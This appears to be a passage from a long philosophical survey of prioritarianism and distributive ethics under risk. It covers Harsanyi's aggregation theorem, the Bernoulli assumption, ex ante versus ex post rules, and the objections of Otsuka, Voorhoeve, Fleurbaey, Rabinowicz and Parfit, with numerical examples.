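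- the rankings satisfy *ex ante Pareto*. If two prospects are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall, and if one is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody else, it is better overall.

(Harsanyi was thinking of people's preferences, whereas philosophers usually speak of how good a prospect is for a person.) It follows that the overall value of any prospect p is a weighted sum of personal utilities,

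V(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + a_NU_N(p) + b,

where the weights a₁, …, a_N are positive. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise about the overall ranking because it leaves no room for the value of a fair lottery, but most of the debate about priority has concerned ex ante Pareto and the meaning of the utilities.

### Why the premises yield a sum

Take two people, Ann and Ben, and assume for simplicity that every combination of utilities is possible. Write V(10, 0) for the overall value of an outcome in which Ann's utility is 10 and Ben's is 0, and set V(0, 0) at 0. This notation already relies on ex ante Pareto, which implies that the overall value depends only on the two personal utilities. Now compare two ways of tossing a coin:

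| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate luck | Ann 10, Ben 0 | Ann 0, Ben 10 |
| Shared luck | Ann 10, Ben 10 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |

Ann's expected utility is 5 either way, and so is Ben's. The two tosses are equally good for each of them, and therefore equally good overall. Because the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory,

½V(10, 0) + ½V(0, 10) = ½V(10, 10) + ½V(0, 0),

and so V(10, 10) = V(10, 0) + V(0, 10). The same reasoning works for any other pair of utilities, which means that the overall value always splits into a term for Ann and a term for Ben.

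We can find the size of Ann's term by holding Ben's utility at 0. For Ann, a utility of 5 for certain is as good as an even chance of 10 or 0. Ben has nothing at stake, so the two prospects are equally good overall, and V(5, 0) is half of V(10, 0). The same reasoning with other probabilities shows that Ann's term is proportional to her utility. Ben's term is likewise proportional to his, so V is α × (Ann's utility) + β × (Ben's utility). Both α and β are positive because it is better overall if one of them gains and the other does not lose.

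Suppose the utilities are levels of well-being. As in Broome's coin-toss example, egalitarians prefer the toss in which both people share the same luck, while a prioritarian who maximises the expected value of the weighted sum considers the two tosses equally good. (There are other prioritarian rules for risk.) This prioritarian objects to the claim that V(5, 0) is only half of V(10, 0), because they think the first half of Ann's rise from 0 to 10 should count for more than the second. Egalitarians and prioritarians therefore both reject ex ante Pareto, but in different applications.

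The theorem doesn't make α and β equal. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by ten, α falls to a tenth of its previous value, so the weights mean nothing until we have a way to compare Ann's utility with Ben's. Sometimes the weights are not unique. If Ann and Ben have the same utility in every outcome, weights of 1 and 1 give the same ranking as weights of 1.5 and 0.5. Harsanyi later proposed choosing the units so that everyone's weight is the same, but as Mongin and Pivato point out, none of the premises justifies that choice.

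The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about the chance of rain, and the value of a prospect depends on whether it rains. The overall expected value has two terms, one for rain and one for no rain. The weighted sum of their expected utilities has four, because each person has a utility and a probability for each case. If they agree on the chance of rain, we can factor it out and the two expressions match. If they differ in both probabilities and utilities, no single probability will make the expressions match for every prospect. Mongin proved in 1995 that the premises then contradict one another, as long as Ann and Ben rank at least one pair of prospects the same way.

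### What the utilities measure

Harsanyi took the theorem to support utilitarianism. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem yields a sum of utilities, which need not be amounts of well-being.

Mongin and Pivato explain the objection with a choice between $500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Suppose someone prefers the $500. Utilities of 0 for nothing, 6 for $500 and 10 for $1,000 would fit this preference, since the gamble's expected utility is 5. On these numbers, the first $500 adds 6 and the second adds 4. If we cube the expected utility of every prospect, the gamble scores 125 and the sure amounts score 0, 216 and 1,000. The ranking of prospects stays the same, but the first $500 now adds 216 and the second adds 784. The person's preferences among prospects therefore don't show which $500 does them more good. The original numbers are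 more convenient because we can average them to evaluate a gamble, but this convenience is no evidence that they measure benefits.

We could instead measure benefits by asking directly which of two differences is greater. Most people would say, for instance, that they prefer $1 to nothing more strongly than they prefer $11 to $10. In *The Priority View*, McCarthy calls a measure built from such judgements the *natural measure*, and cites experiments in which people's judgements about strength of preference did not match the utilities implied by their choices between gambles.

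The *Bernoulli assumption*, which Broome named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, would close the gap. It holds that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives that person more expected well-being. So if Leila can either have a given level of well-being for sure or take an even chance of rising or falling from that level by the same amount, the two prospects are equally good for her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one might instead think that the chance of a loss counts for more than an equal chance of an equal gain.

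A person's utility can be written as h(w), where w is well-being and h is increasing. Under the Bernoulli assumption, the graph of h is a straight line. If everyone also counts equally, Harsanyi's weighted sum ranks prospects by the sum of well-being. But if h is concave, because it is reasonable to be cautious about one's own well-being, the theorem gives a sum of concave functions of well-being, which has the same form as the prioritarian formula.

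Sen and Weymark's objection is therefore logically sound, but it doesn't show that the Bernoulli assumption is false. Mongin and Pivato complain that some critics slide from the claim that utilities *might* not measure well-being to the claim that they do not. Further axioms, which we would have to judge on their merits, could connect utilities to well-being. The theorem yields an additive score whether or not the assumption holds.

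### Is priority only a change of scale?

Broome has used the same gap between utility and well-being to question whether prioritarianism is a distinct view. Suppose a prioritarian uses the square root as g. Someone who rises from 4 to 9 gains 5 units of well-being, and someone who rises from 16 to 25 gains 9, but each gain adds 1 to the score. A utilitarian can call the square roots well-being instead. The first person then rises from 2 to 3 and the second from 4 to 5, so each gains 1, and the plain sum ranks every outcome as the prioritarian did.

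Both scales rank people in the same order, from worst off to best off. They differ only in whether the rise from 16 to 25 is a larger benefit than the rise from 4 to 9. If nothing determines whether it is larger, prioritarians and utilitarians have nothing to disagree about.

Adler replies that we should settle how to measure well-being before we rank outcomes morally, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses this reply. Adopting the square roots because they make the plain sum give the desired ranking would be rigging the measure. On any independently plausible measure, adding levels and adding g of those levels are different rules. This is a good reply if an independent measure exists. Broome's challenge is strongest against people who talk about the sizes of benefits without saying what fixes them, such as Parfit, who assumed that we can tell how large a benefit is and then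 ask how much it matters.

In *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, Otsuka argues that we cannot assess the Priority View on that basis. He cites Broome's suggestion that an amount of good gets its meaning from weighing differences, which must be done across people, times or states of the world. Weighing across people builds the moral ranking into the measure, while weighing across states makes the measure depend on attitudes to risk again.

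The remaining option is to measure well-being using lengths of time. Health economists ask people how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years with a particular illness. If the answer is eight, a year with the illness is worth 0.8 of a healthy year. Otsuka points out that this method assumes every extra year adds the same amount of well-being, although later years plausibly add less. The standard way to estimate how much less is to ask people about gambles on the length of their lives, which makes the measure depend on risk again. Direct judgements about differences in well-being, like those behind McCarthy's natural measure, avoid this problem, but we would need some reason to trust them when the lives being compared are very different.

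In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel raises the problem that a *sum* of well-being might not make sense even if we have a good measure of differences. We can add lengths because we can lay two rods end to end and measure the combined rod. Nebel asks what the equivalent would be for the well-being of different people. Harsanyi's theorem offers a partial substitute. In the example of Ann and Ben, the plus sign represents the fact that two coin tosses are equally good, so nobody has to imagine a combined life with a well-being of 20. But this gives meaning only to a sum of utilities, and only for people who accept the theorem's premises. A utilitarian or prioritarian who rejects risk as the measure of well-being must justify the addition in another way, perhaps by treating it as a way to weigh gains to some people against losses to others.

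### Which benefits does priority apply to?

Prioritarians who want a precise measure of well-being have increasingly turned to von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, argues that this has produced two theories. *Primitivist* prioritarians apply their weights to a quantity of well-being they take as basic, and *Technical* prioritarians apply them to utility.

Suppose, for example, that the natural measure puts Ann at 16 and Ben at 4, and that utility is the square root of this measure, so their utilities are 4 and 2. Primitivist prioritarians must think it better for both to be at 10, by the Pigou–Dalton condition. Technical prioritarians apply the condition to utility, so they must think it better for both to have a utility of 3. That puts both at 9 on the natural measure and lowers the total on that measure by 2. Someone who ranks outcomes by total utility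 treats 16 and 4 as exactly as good as 9 and 9, and is a prioritarian by the natural measure but a utilitarian by the utility measure.

Greaves concludes that the intuition of priority to the worse off gives no support to the Technical version. McCarthy doubts that people have reliable intuitions about how to distribute units that exist only because of a theorem about gambles. He also observes that Parfit's 1991 lecture does not mention risk, whereas the 2012 paper in effect accepts the Bernoulli assumption. If Parfit's intuition stayed the same when the measure changed, it was probably never about a particular measure.

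Otsuka makes a different objection to the Technical version, that it counts the same consideration twice. In one example, a teenager has an even chance of developing a severe disability. His aunt, a manager, must quickly assign his parent to a job in the city, where there is treatment, or in the suburb, and she can't find out which he would prefer. The suburb would benefit him slightly more if he stays healthy than the city would if he becomes disabled, so the suburb has the higher expected utility, but a prioritarian weighting favours the city.

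But Otsuka measures utility by the preferences that the nephew would have if he were fully informed, rational and thinking only of himself. Those preferences already take account of how much worse going without help would be if he were disabled. The same is true in Parfit's example of pain on a mountain top, since a rational person may care more about relief from a given pain when life is going badly. If the aunt added further weight for the same reason, she would be double counting and choosing against what it is rational for her nephew to want.

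Parfit could accept the axioms and deny that the resulting utilities measure well-being. Otsuka thinks Parfit cannot give this reply, because he holds that the best life for someone is the one they have most self-interested reason to want. This argument seems insufficient, because someone can accept that well-being is connected with rational preference about *which* prospect is better while denying that utility gives the *size* of the benefit. Otsuka's argument is a serious problem for prioritarians who accept the Bernoulli assumption, but it does not show that prioritarians must accept that assumption.

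### Defining priority without units

McCarthy's *Priority Principle* avoids the dispute over scales by defining priority through a comparison between gambles, without numbers. Suppose that a middling level of well-being for certain is as good for a person as an even chance of a higher level or a lower one. According to the principle, it is then better overall for everyone to have the middling level than for everyone to share an even chance of the higher or the lower. Because the principle is stated without amounts of well-being, no change of scale can turn it into utilitarianism.

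McCarthy combines the principle with *Anteriority*, the condition that two options are equally good if each person faces the same prospect in both. Anteriority implies that shared luck and separate luck are equally good for Ann and Ben, so it distinguishes prioritarians from egalitarians.

As defined, the Priority Principle applies even if there is only one person in the world. If Nagel's second child is that person, and an even chance of 14 or 6 is exactly as good for the child as 10 for certain, a prioritarian must say that 10 for certain is better overall, though it is no better for the child. If the gamble were improved very slightly, it would be better for the child but, on this view, still worse overall. Parfit suggested that a contractualist, who looks for principles that everyone could accept, need not accept the utilitarian view of such cases. McCarthy replies that nothing could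 be more acceptable to a sole inhabitant than the idea that what is better for that person is better overall.

The best defence of the priority view that McCarthy can find starts from Rawls's remarks about compensation. When we ask whether a gamble on a coin toss is good for Ann, the chance of a gain can make up for the risk of a loss, because both would be Ann's. But if the coin lands tails, the life Ann would have had after heads does nothing to improve the life she actually has. From that point of view, the outcome is just as bad as if the good life had been meant for somebody else, so perhaps the overall ranking should be more cautious than Ann's own. But it is unclear why the same thought should not make Ann more cautious too, which would remove the difference between the two rankings. McCarthy also doubts this defence, and in the end rejects the priority view on ethical and conceptual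 grounds.

In an earlier paper, *Utilitarianism and prioritarianism I*, McCarthy (2006) proposes that the claims we all accept about the two theories determine how to measure a person's good. On this approach, the Bernoulli assumption is true and prioritarianism is meaningful. That answers Broome's charge, but it leaves prioritarians exposed to Otsuka's objection.

### If personal caution matches the weighting function

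Prioritarians can keep all of Harsanyi's premises if they give up the Bernoulli assumption and suppose that h, which describes how risk affects a person's good, is the same function as g. The reason is that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values:

expected value of [g(w₁) + … + g(w_N)] = expected g(w₁) + … + expected g(w_N).

If h is g, each term on the right is one person's expected utility. A prospect that is better for somebody and worse for nobody then always has a higher score, as ex ante Pareto requires.

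For example, let g be the square root, and suppose the choice is between 48 for both Ann and Ben and a coin toss that puts one of them at 80 and the other at 20. The priority-weighted sum ranks the equal outcome higher, because levels of 80 and 20 are as good as 45 each. Under the Bernoulli assumption, this ranking goes against the interests of both, since the toss gives each an expected 50. But if h is also the square root, the toss is worth only 45 to each of them, and both are better off with 48. The plain sum then conflicts with the interests of both, since it ranks the toss higher, by 100 to 96.

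| A person's good follows the expected value of | Does the plain sum satisfy ex ante Pareto? | Does the priority-weighted sum? |
|---|---|---|
| w (Bernoulli assumption) | Yes | No |
| g(w) | No | Yes |
| Some other non-linear function of w | No | No |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that dropping the Bernoulli assumption neutralises the utilitarian argument from ex ante Pareto. McCarthy allows that it is fairly natural to think caution about one's own well-being is reasonable, which would make h concave. But the bottom row of the table shows how exactly the priority weighting must match h, so prioritarians can no longer decide how much priority to give by thinking about distribution alone. In the Atkinson family, Nagel's family should move to the city only if γ is nearly 1.9 or more. Anyone who chooses the city on that basis must also accept that an even chance of 20 or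 10 is better for a single person than an even chance of 25 or 9, even though its expected value is 2 units lower. The match must also hold for everyone. If h were the square root for Ann and a straight line for Ben, the premises would require a different function for each of them, and swapping their levels of well-being could change the score.

Whether this rescues prioritarianism depends on how we define it. The resulting score adds up a concave function of well-being, so it is prioritarian by the usual definition. But it violates McCarthy's Priority Principle, because a gamble that everyone shares is exactly as good overall as it is for each person, so McCarthy would class it as utilitarian. Broome could also call it utilitarian, by treating h(w) as well-being. The choice of definition doesn't change the ranking, or help someone who would rather that Ann and Ben had the same luck. If the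 utilities in the two coin tosses fully describe how well off Ann and Ben would be, that person has to reject ex ante Pareto, whichever scale we use for well-being.

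## Priority when outcomes are uncertain

When a choice has several possible results, a prioritarian must apply the weighting function either to each person's possible levels of well-being, before averaging over the probabilities, or to each person's expected level. Most writers on this question accept the Bernoulli assumption, that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it gives that person more expected well-being. We will assume this for now.

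### Three ways to score a prospect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three prioritarian rules. Let x₁, …, x_k be the possible outcomes of a prospect and p₁, …, p_k their probabilities. *Ex post* prioritarianism takes the expected value of the priority-weighted sum:

p₁·priority(x₁) + … + p_k·priority(x_k).

*Ex ante* prioritarianism first works out each person's expected well-being, mᵢ = p₁wᵢ(x₁) + … + p_kwᵢ(x_k), and applies the weighting function to that:

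g(m₁) + g(m₂) + … + g(m_N).

The remaining rule replaces each possible distribution with its equally distributed equivalent, E, and takes the expected value of the result:

p₁E(x₁) + … + p_kE(x_k).

Suppose that Ann and Ben can either have 46 each for certain or let a coin decide how well their lives go. The coin could give them opposite luck, with one at 80 and the other at 20, or shared luck, with both at 80 or both at 20. With the square root as g, the scores are as follows (only numbers in the same row are comparable):

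| Rule | 46 each | Opposite luck | Shared luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | 13.56 | 13.42 | 13.42 |
| Ex ante | 13.56 | 14.14 | 14.14 |
| Equivalent-based | 46 | 45 | 50 |

Ann and Ben each expect 50 from either toss. The ex ante score depends only on those expectations, so it is higher for either toss than for 46 each. The ex post score is higher for 46 each, because the possible fall to 20 weighs more than the possible rise to 80. Only the equivalent-based rule distinguishes between the two tosses, because shared luck produces no inequality.

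### Why state dominance and ex ante Pareto conflict

In opposite luck, the coin toss leads to (80, 20) if it lands heads and (20, 80) if it lands tails. Both outcomes are only as good as 45 each, so both are worse than 46 each. By state dominance, 46 each is therefore the better prospect. But the toss gives both Ann and Ben a higher expected level, so it is better by ex ante Pareto, and no rule can satisfy both conditions here.

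The conflict doesn't depend on the square root. Pigou–Dalton implies that 50 each is better than (80, 20), and by continuity some slightly lower level for everyone, 50 − ε, is also better than (80, 20). The same argument then works with 50 − ε in place of 46. The argument doesn't use separability either, so people who score outcomes by a rank-weighted sum or subtract a penalty for inequality have to make the same choice between the two conditions.

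Parfit credits Wlodek Rabinowicz with first noticing the conflict. Rabinowicz's *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty* (2001) argues that prioritarians should keep the Pareto principle for outcomes but give it up for prospects (ex ante Pareto). On this account, the weights are moral, not prudential. They determine how much Ann's well-being contributes to the overall good, but not how good a gamble is for Ann. A prospect can therefore be better for everyone but worse overall. In correspondence with Rabinowicz, Crisp suggested keeping ex ante Pareto and giving up state dominance instead. Rabinowicz considers this too radical.

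The encyclopedia entry tests the rules against two further conditions. The first requires the ranking of prospects to follow the expected value of some score that ranks outcomes correctly. The second extends separability to prospects, so that the ranking does not depend on the levels of people who are sure to be unaffected.

| Rule | Expected value of outcomes | State dominance | Ex ante Pareto | Separability for prospects |
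|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ex ante | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equivalent-based | Yes | Yes | Only if everyone is equally well off in each state | No |

If the Bernoulli assumption is false and each person's good follows the expected value of g(w), the ex post rule satisfies all four conditions. The equivalent-based rule then violates ex ante Pareto even when everyone shares the same luck.

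### Risks that everyone shares

In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) objects to both of the older rules. His example against the ex ante rule is climate change. Suppose warming will either help people at extreme latitudes and harm people nearer the equator, or do the reverse, and the distribution of well-being will be much worse either way. If nobody's expected well-being falls, the ex ante rule counts warming as harmless, though it is certain to end badly by the rule's own standard for outcomes.

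The objection to the ex post rule concerns cases where everyone shares the same luck. The rule favours 46 each over the toss, even though everyone expects more from the toss and it cannot create inequality. Fleurbaey doubts that a concern about inequality can justify overriding people's interests when no inequality can arise. Some people would still avoid the toss because bad luck would be a catastrophe for the whole population. Fleurbaey suspects that they are worried about the survival of later generations, whom a full list of the people affected would already include.

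In 2015 the philosopher Toby Ord gave a counterexample in which prioritarianism recommends an act that increases inequality, lowers total well-being and worsens everyone's expectations. In a case with the same pattern, suppose Ann and Ben start with shared luck, and we could switch them to a toss that puts one of them at 60 and the other at 38. Each person's expected level falls from 50 to 49, the expected total falls from 100 to 98, and they are certain to end up 22 apart instead of equal. The ex post score nevertheless rises from 13.42 to 13.91, so the ex post rule favors the switch, while both of the other rules reject it. A defender can reply that shared luck carries an even chance of leaving both people at 20, and that making sure nobody falls that low matters a lot. Still, anyone who came to prioritarianism looking for a substitute for egalitarianism will find the switch hard to accept.

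Fleurbaey derives the equivalent-based rule from three conditions. The first is dominance. The second is that when outcomes are certain, whatever is better for everyone is better overall. The third is that when everyone shares exactly the same risk, a prospect that gives everyone more expected well-being is better. If the ranking is also continuous, we can replace the distribution in each state with an equal one at that state's level E. This makes no state better or worse, so by dominance the prospect is as good as before. Everyone now shares the same risk, and each person's expected well-being is the expected value of E, so the third condition requires ranking prospects by that expected value.

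The drawback is that people whom the choice does not affect can change the ranking. Rabinowicz makes this point about a rule of the same type, using a story about Robinson Crusoe and Friday. Suppose that Robinson, while alone, can have either 48 for certain or an even chance of 80 or 20. With the square root as g, the equivalent-based rule ranks the gamble higher, by 50 to 48. If Friday then arrives, and will be at 64 whatever Robinson does, the gamble scores about 55.3 and the safe option about 55.7, so the rule now ranks the safe option higher. If Friday were at 9, it would still rank the gamble higher. Rabinowicz finds it counterintuitive that an unaffected person should change the ranking, and prefers the ex post rule, which ranks the safe option higher with or without Friday. Fleurbaey accepts that this is a practical drawback.

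### Choices made in sequence

Ex ante rules have a problem of their own when choices are made in sequence. Before the toss, opposite luck scores 14.14. Once the coin has landed, one person is at 80 and the other at 20 for certain, and the score drops to 13.42. The ex ante rule then favours tossing the coin again, and will do so after every toss. Fleurbaey mentions a reply by the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who would let decisions depend on the past. If we calculate everyone's expectations at one relevant time, a single toss is enough.

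Johan Gustafsson has also objected that ex ante prioritarianism can leave everybody worse off over a sequence of choices. Suppose that an official can either guarantee Ann and Ben 47 each or toss the coin for opposite luck, and that after the toss the official may still replace the result with 46 each. The toss is better than 47 each under the ex ante rule, since both people expect 50. After the toss, 46 each scores 13.56 and the actual result only 13.42, so the official replaces it. Ann and Ben both end up at 46 when they could have had 47. This is a problem for the rule because its main attraction is that it never conflicts with what is better for everyone.

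An official who foresees the second choice can settle for 47 each at the start. Under Epstein and Segal's remedy, the official would instead stand by the result of the toss and tell the person at 20 that they once had an even chance of 80. That keeps the rule consistent, but it makes a person's earlier prospects a reason not to help them when they are badly off now.

### One child or two

Critics of the ex post rule have concentrated on choices that affect only one person. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, argue from such choices that the Priority View is mistaken. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2018), in *Equality versus Priority*, restate the argument with a version of Nagel's family, using these levels:

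| | Healthy child | Disabled child |
|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 |

In the two-child version, the columns stand for two siblings, and the parents know which of them will be disabled. In the one-child version, the columns stand for two equally likely futures of a single child, Cathy. The family must move before anyone knows how her health will develop, and cannot move again.

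With the square root as g, the disabled sibling's rise from 30 to 39 adds about 0.77 to the score and the healthy sibling's rise from 60 to 70 adds about 0.62, so the city is better. For Cathy, the ex post rule halves both numbers, so it still favours the city, although her expected level is 49.5 there and 50 in the suburb.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve make two criticisms. The first is that someone who cared only about the child would choose the suburb, as in Otsuka's case of the aunt and her nephew, so a morality that requires the city goes against the interests of the only person affected. The second is that the rule treats a trade-off between Cathy's possible futures exactly like a trade-off between two children. If the family moves to the suburb and Cathy becomes disabled, her parents can tell her that the move was the best bet for her. They can't justify the move this way to the disabled sibling,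 who never had a chance of reaching 70. Rawls accused utilitarians of ignoring the separateness of persons, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve accuse prioritarians of ignoring both that and the unity of a single person's life. They acknowledge that Dennis McKerlie had noticed both features of the view in 1984.

*In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) replies that priority is a plausible response to the separateness of persons. Porter concedes that prioritarians may disregard the unity of the individual, but denies that this straightforwardly counts against a theory of distributive justice.

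The objection has different force against different rules, which becomes clearer if we add a case where there are two children and a coin decides which of them will be disabled:

| Case | Ex post | Ex ante | Equivalent-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child, even chance of disability | City | Suburb | Suburb |
| Two children, parents know which is disabled | City | City | City |
| Two children, a coin decides which is disabled | City | Suburb | City |

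Otsuka's judgements about cases of these three kinds match the last column. But the match depends on considering Cathy in isolation, as Otsuka and Voorhoeve ask us to. If she has one sibling who will be at level 12 or higher wherever the family lives, the equivalent-based rule switches from the suburb to the city.

### Parfit's replies

Parfit answers with an example about two strangers, Tom and Ted. We could either raise someone badly off from 10 to 20 or raise someone well off from 80 to 91, but we must choose without knowing who is in which position. In the first case, one of the two is badly off and the other is well off, and each is equally likely to be the one who is badly off. In the second case, our choice affects only Tom, who is equally likely to be badly off or well off. Tom has the same chances of the same benefits in both cases, so Parfit finds it hard to see how we could have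 to choose the benefit for someone badly off in the first case but not in the second.

Otsuka might point out that the smaller benefit is certain to go to someone badly off in the two-person case but only likely to in the one-person case. Parfit replies that a good reason to bring about an effect is normally also a reason to make that effect likely. If we should save ten lives for certain instead of five, we should also prefer an even chance of saving ten to an even chance of saving five.

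This reply exposes a weakness in the objection. When the disabled sibling's condition is known in advance, the child has no prospect of gain, which is why we cannot justify the suburb to that child. But when the outcome depends on a coin toss, both children have a prospect of gain, so we could give each of them the justification we would give Cathy. If it is sufficient for Cathy, it is unclear why it is insufficient for them. An ex ante prioritarian would accept it in both cases, but would then violate state dominance.

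Parfit also notes that egalitarians will usually agree with prioritarians about the one-person case. If most other people are at 50, raising Tom from 10 to 20 reduces inequality, and raising him from 80 to 91 increases it. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept this but object to the prioritarian's explanation. They test it by setting aside everyone else's well-being or imagining a world where no inequality is possible. Parfit calls this the *isolation test* and thinks prioritarianism passes it. Suppose either everyone will suffer greatly or everyone will be very happy. We can relieve some of the suffering if it occurs, or provide a slightly larger benefit if everyone is happy. Parfit would relieve the suffering, even though no inequality is at stake and everyone's expected benefit is smaller.

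Voorhoeve responds that this may show a special concern for suffering, whatever the sufferer's level of well-being. Parfit's comparison of the two hells avoids this difficulty, since both worlds contain only suffering. But neither world involves risk, so although the comparison can support giving priority to the worse off, it doesn't show whether to weight levels before or after averaging.

Parfit combines the Priority View with other moral principles to avoid the seemingly absurd conclusion that Cathy would act wrongly if she chose the better bet for herself. In one of his medical cases, a patient, Dick, is equally likely to become severely or only slightly disabled. Doctors can either partly cure the severe condition or wholly cure the slight one, which would be a slightly greater benefit. If Dick is unconscious and his wishes are unknown, Parfit thinks the doctors should be cautious and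 treat the severe condition. If Dick can tell them that he prefers the other treatment, they should respect his choice, and he does nothing wrong by choosing it. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection still applies when the person cannot choose, which is why their examples involve children.

### A shift in weight

Otsuka and Voorhoeve also argue that a possible gain should count for less against a possible loss when the gain would go to someone else. In Parfit's version of the argument, Jack is 40 and has a disease. A safe treatment would let him live to 70, while a risky one would give him an even chance of living to 90 or only to 60. Suppose each year is an equal benefit, and a prioritarian thinks the risky treatment is very slightly better. In the two-person case, the safe treatment would let both Jack and Jill live to 70. With the risky treatment, it is equally likely that Jack lives to 60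 and Jill to 70, or that Jack lives to 70 and Jill to 90. Jack would therefore bear all the risk for a gain that only Jill could receive. The possible gain and loss are the same size as before, so the risky treatment is again better under the ex post rule. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this could be wrong.

As a claim about how good the outcomes are, Parfit replies, this cannot be right. It would imply that twenty more years for Jack make the outcome better by more than twenty more years for Jill. As a claim about what we ought to do, he accepts it, and proposes a mixed principle to explain it. We have stronger reasons to give people benefits, or expected benefits, the worse off they are *or can expect to be*. To make the cases comparable, suppose that Jill exists in the one-person case too and lives to 70 whatever happens:

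| Risky treatment | Jack's life expectancy | Jill's life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Only Jack affected | 75 | 70 |
| Jack and Jill affected | 65 | 80 |

The total is 145 in both rows, but in the second row Jack can expect to live only to 65. That weakens the reason for the risky treatment. Since that reason was only slightly stronger to begin with, the safe treatment may now be better. The same principle supports tossing a coin when we can save only one of two people.

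Parfit doesn't give a formula for the mixed principle, but a simple way to make it exact is to average the ex post and ex ante scores. Fleurbaey objects that such averages combine the drawbacks of both approaches, and Ann and Ben's toss for opposite luck shows this. With the square root, the toss has an average score of 13.78, so it is as good as about 47.5 each. It therefore ranks above 46 each, which violates state dominance, and below 49 each, which violates ex ante Pareto. The mixed principle gives the answer Parfit wants about Jack and Jill by violating both conditions, each in a different range of cases.

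### Deciding as if fully informed

Prioritarians who reject ex ante Pareto need to explain what is wrong with it, since a prospect that is better for everyone looks hard to oppose. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, offer an explanation that doesn't rely on priority in particular. They begin with the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision on whether to recommend routine mammograms for all women aged 40 to 49. The task force judged that for each woman the expected harms of screening slightly outweighed the expected benefits, and it recommended against screening. But screening would have considerably helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off.

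Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. Full sight has a utility of 1, a considerable impairment 0.8 and a severe one 0.65. One medicine leaves both children at 0.8. Another leaves one child at 1 and the other at 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the one with full sight. The second medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, which is higher than 0.8, so by ex ante Pareto Teresa should use it.

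Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if Teresa knew which child would end up at 0.65, she should choose 0.8 for both. They argue that each child's guardian would agree to the gamble only because neither knows how it will turn out, and that a fully informed guardian would represent a child's interests better. Teresa cannot consult fully informed guardians, but she knows that they would disagree, that one child would lose by the gamble, and that she would side with that child whoever it was. They conclude that she already knows what she would choose with full information, so it is irrational for her to choose anything else.

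The principle behind this argument is close to state dominance. The argument is appealing because it presents state dominance as a demand to respect people's real interests, when it might have seemed a technical condition that overrides them. But a utilitarian would reject the assumption about what Teresa should do when she knows the result, because the unequal outcome has the larger total, 1.65 against 1.6. Some prioritarians would reject it too, since with these figures the unequal outcome is better under the square root and the logarithm, and the equal one is only narrowly better with γ = 2. Other figures would suit a milder prioritarian, but the argument has to assume some priority to the worse off or some concern for equality.

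Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also stress that the argument applies only when full information would favour the same option in every state. Cathy's case does not meet this condition, because her parents would choose the city if they knew she would become disabled and the suburb if they knew she would not. Cases in which everyone shares the same luck do not meet it either. The argument therefore counts against the ex ante rule but gives no reason to prefer the ex post rule to the equivalent-based one.

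*Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* raises a related doubt about whether ex ante Pareto is fully defined. What a person can expect depends on how we pick that person out. The gamble offers 0.825 to Adam and 0.825 to Bill, but only 0.65 to "the child who will do worse from the gamble", who is certainly one of them. If the principle requires a prospect to be better for people however we pick them out, it does not favour the gamble, and the conflict with state dominance disappears in this case. If one suitable way of picking them out is enough, the principle becomes a version of utilitarianism.

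### Actual outcomes, and where uncertainty ends

Holtug avoids ranking prospects. On his *factualist* view, as the encyclopedia entry describes it, one choice is better than another if and only if it would actually lead to a better outcome. The right choice for Cathy is then the suburb if she will in fact stay healthy and the city if she will not. The weighting function g cannot conflict with her interests, because g always increases with a person's level.

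Her parents don't know which outcome they will get, so they still need a procedure for deciding. Holtug thinks they should adopt whichever procedure best brings about outcomes that rank highly by prioritarian standards. The choice of procedure is then largely empirical. The best procedure might sometimes be to maximise the expected priority-weighted sum, in which case the parents would move to the city after all. Otsuka and Voorhoeve could then repeat their objection against the procedure.

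Factualists and ex post prioritarians both need a clear distinction between outcomes and prospects, which Rabinowicz points out is hard to draw. The statistician Leonard Savage described a cook who has broken five eggs into a bowl and wonders whether to add a sixth, which may be rotten. The apparent outcome "no omelette" leaves open whether the cook will miss lunch, be irritable all afternoon or overeat in the evening. Many decision theorists think we would find further uncertainty in any outcome if we looked closely enough.

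The level of detail in which we describe outcomes matters to an ex post prioritarian but not to a utilitarian, for whom the expected total is the same at every level. With the square root as the priority function, a person recorded as being at 50 adds 7.07 to the score. If that 50 is really the average of an even chance of 80 or 20, the person should add only 6.71. Rabinowicz concludes that prioritarians must treat outcomes as complete possible worlds, in which every question of fact has an answer. Public bodies have to work with much coarser descriptions. If a health ministry uses the average life expectancy of each group of patients as their level of well-being and then applies a concave function, it is using the ex ante rule within each group, even if it calls the result ex post.

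## Fair lotteries and the limits of expected value

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally, would benefit from it equally and have waited equally long. Whoever gets the kidney will be at 80, and the other will be at 20. The hospital could give it to Ann or toss a coin. Many people think the toss is better, because it gives both patients a chance. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a case of this form against Harsanyi. The kidney version comes from Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, who call the preference for the toss *Diamond Fairness*.

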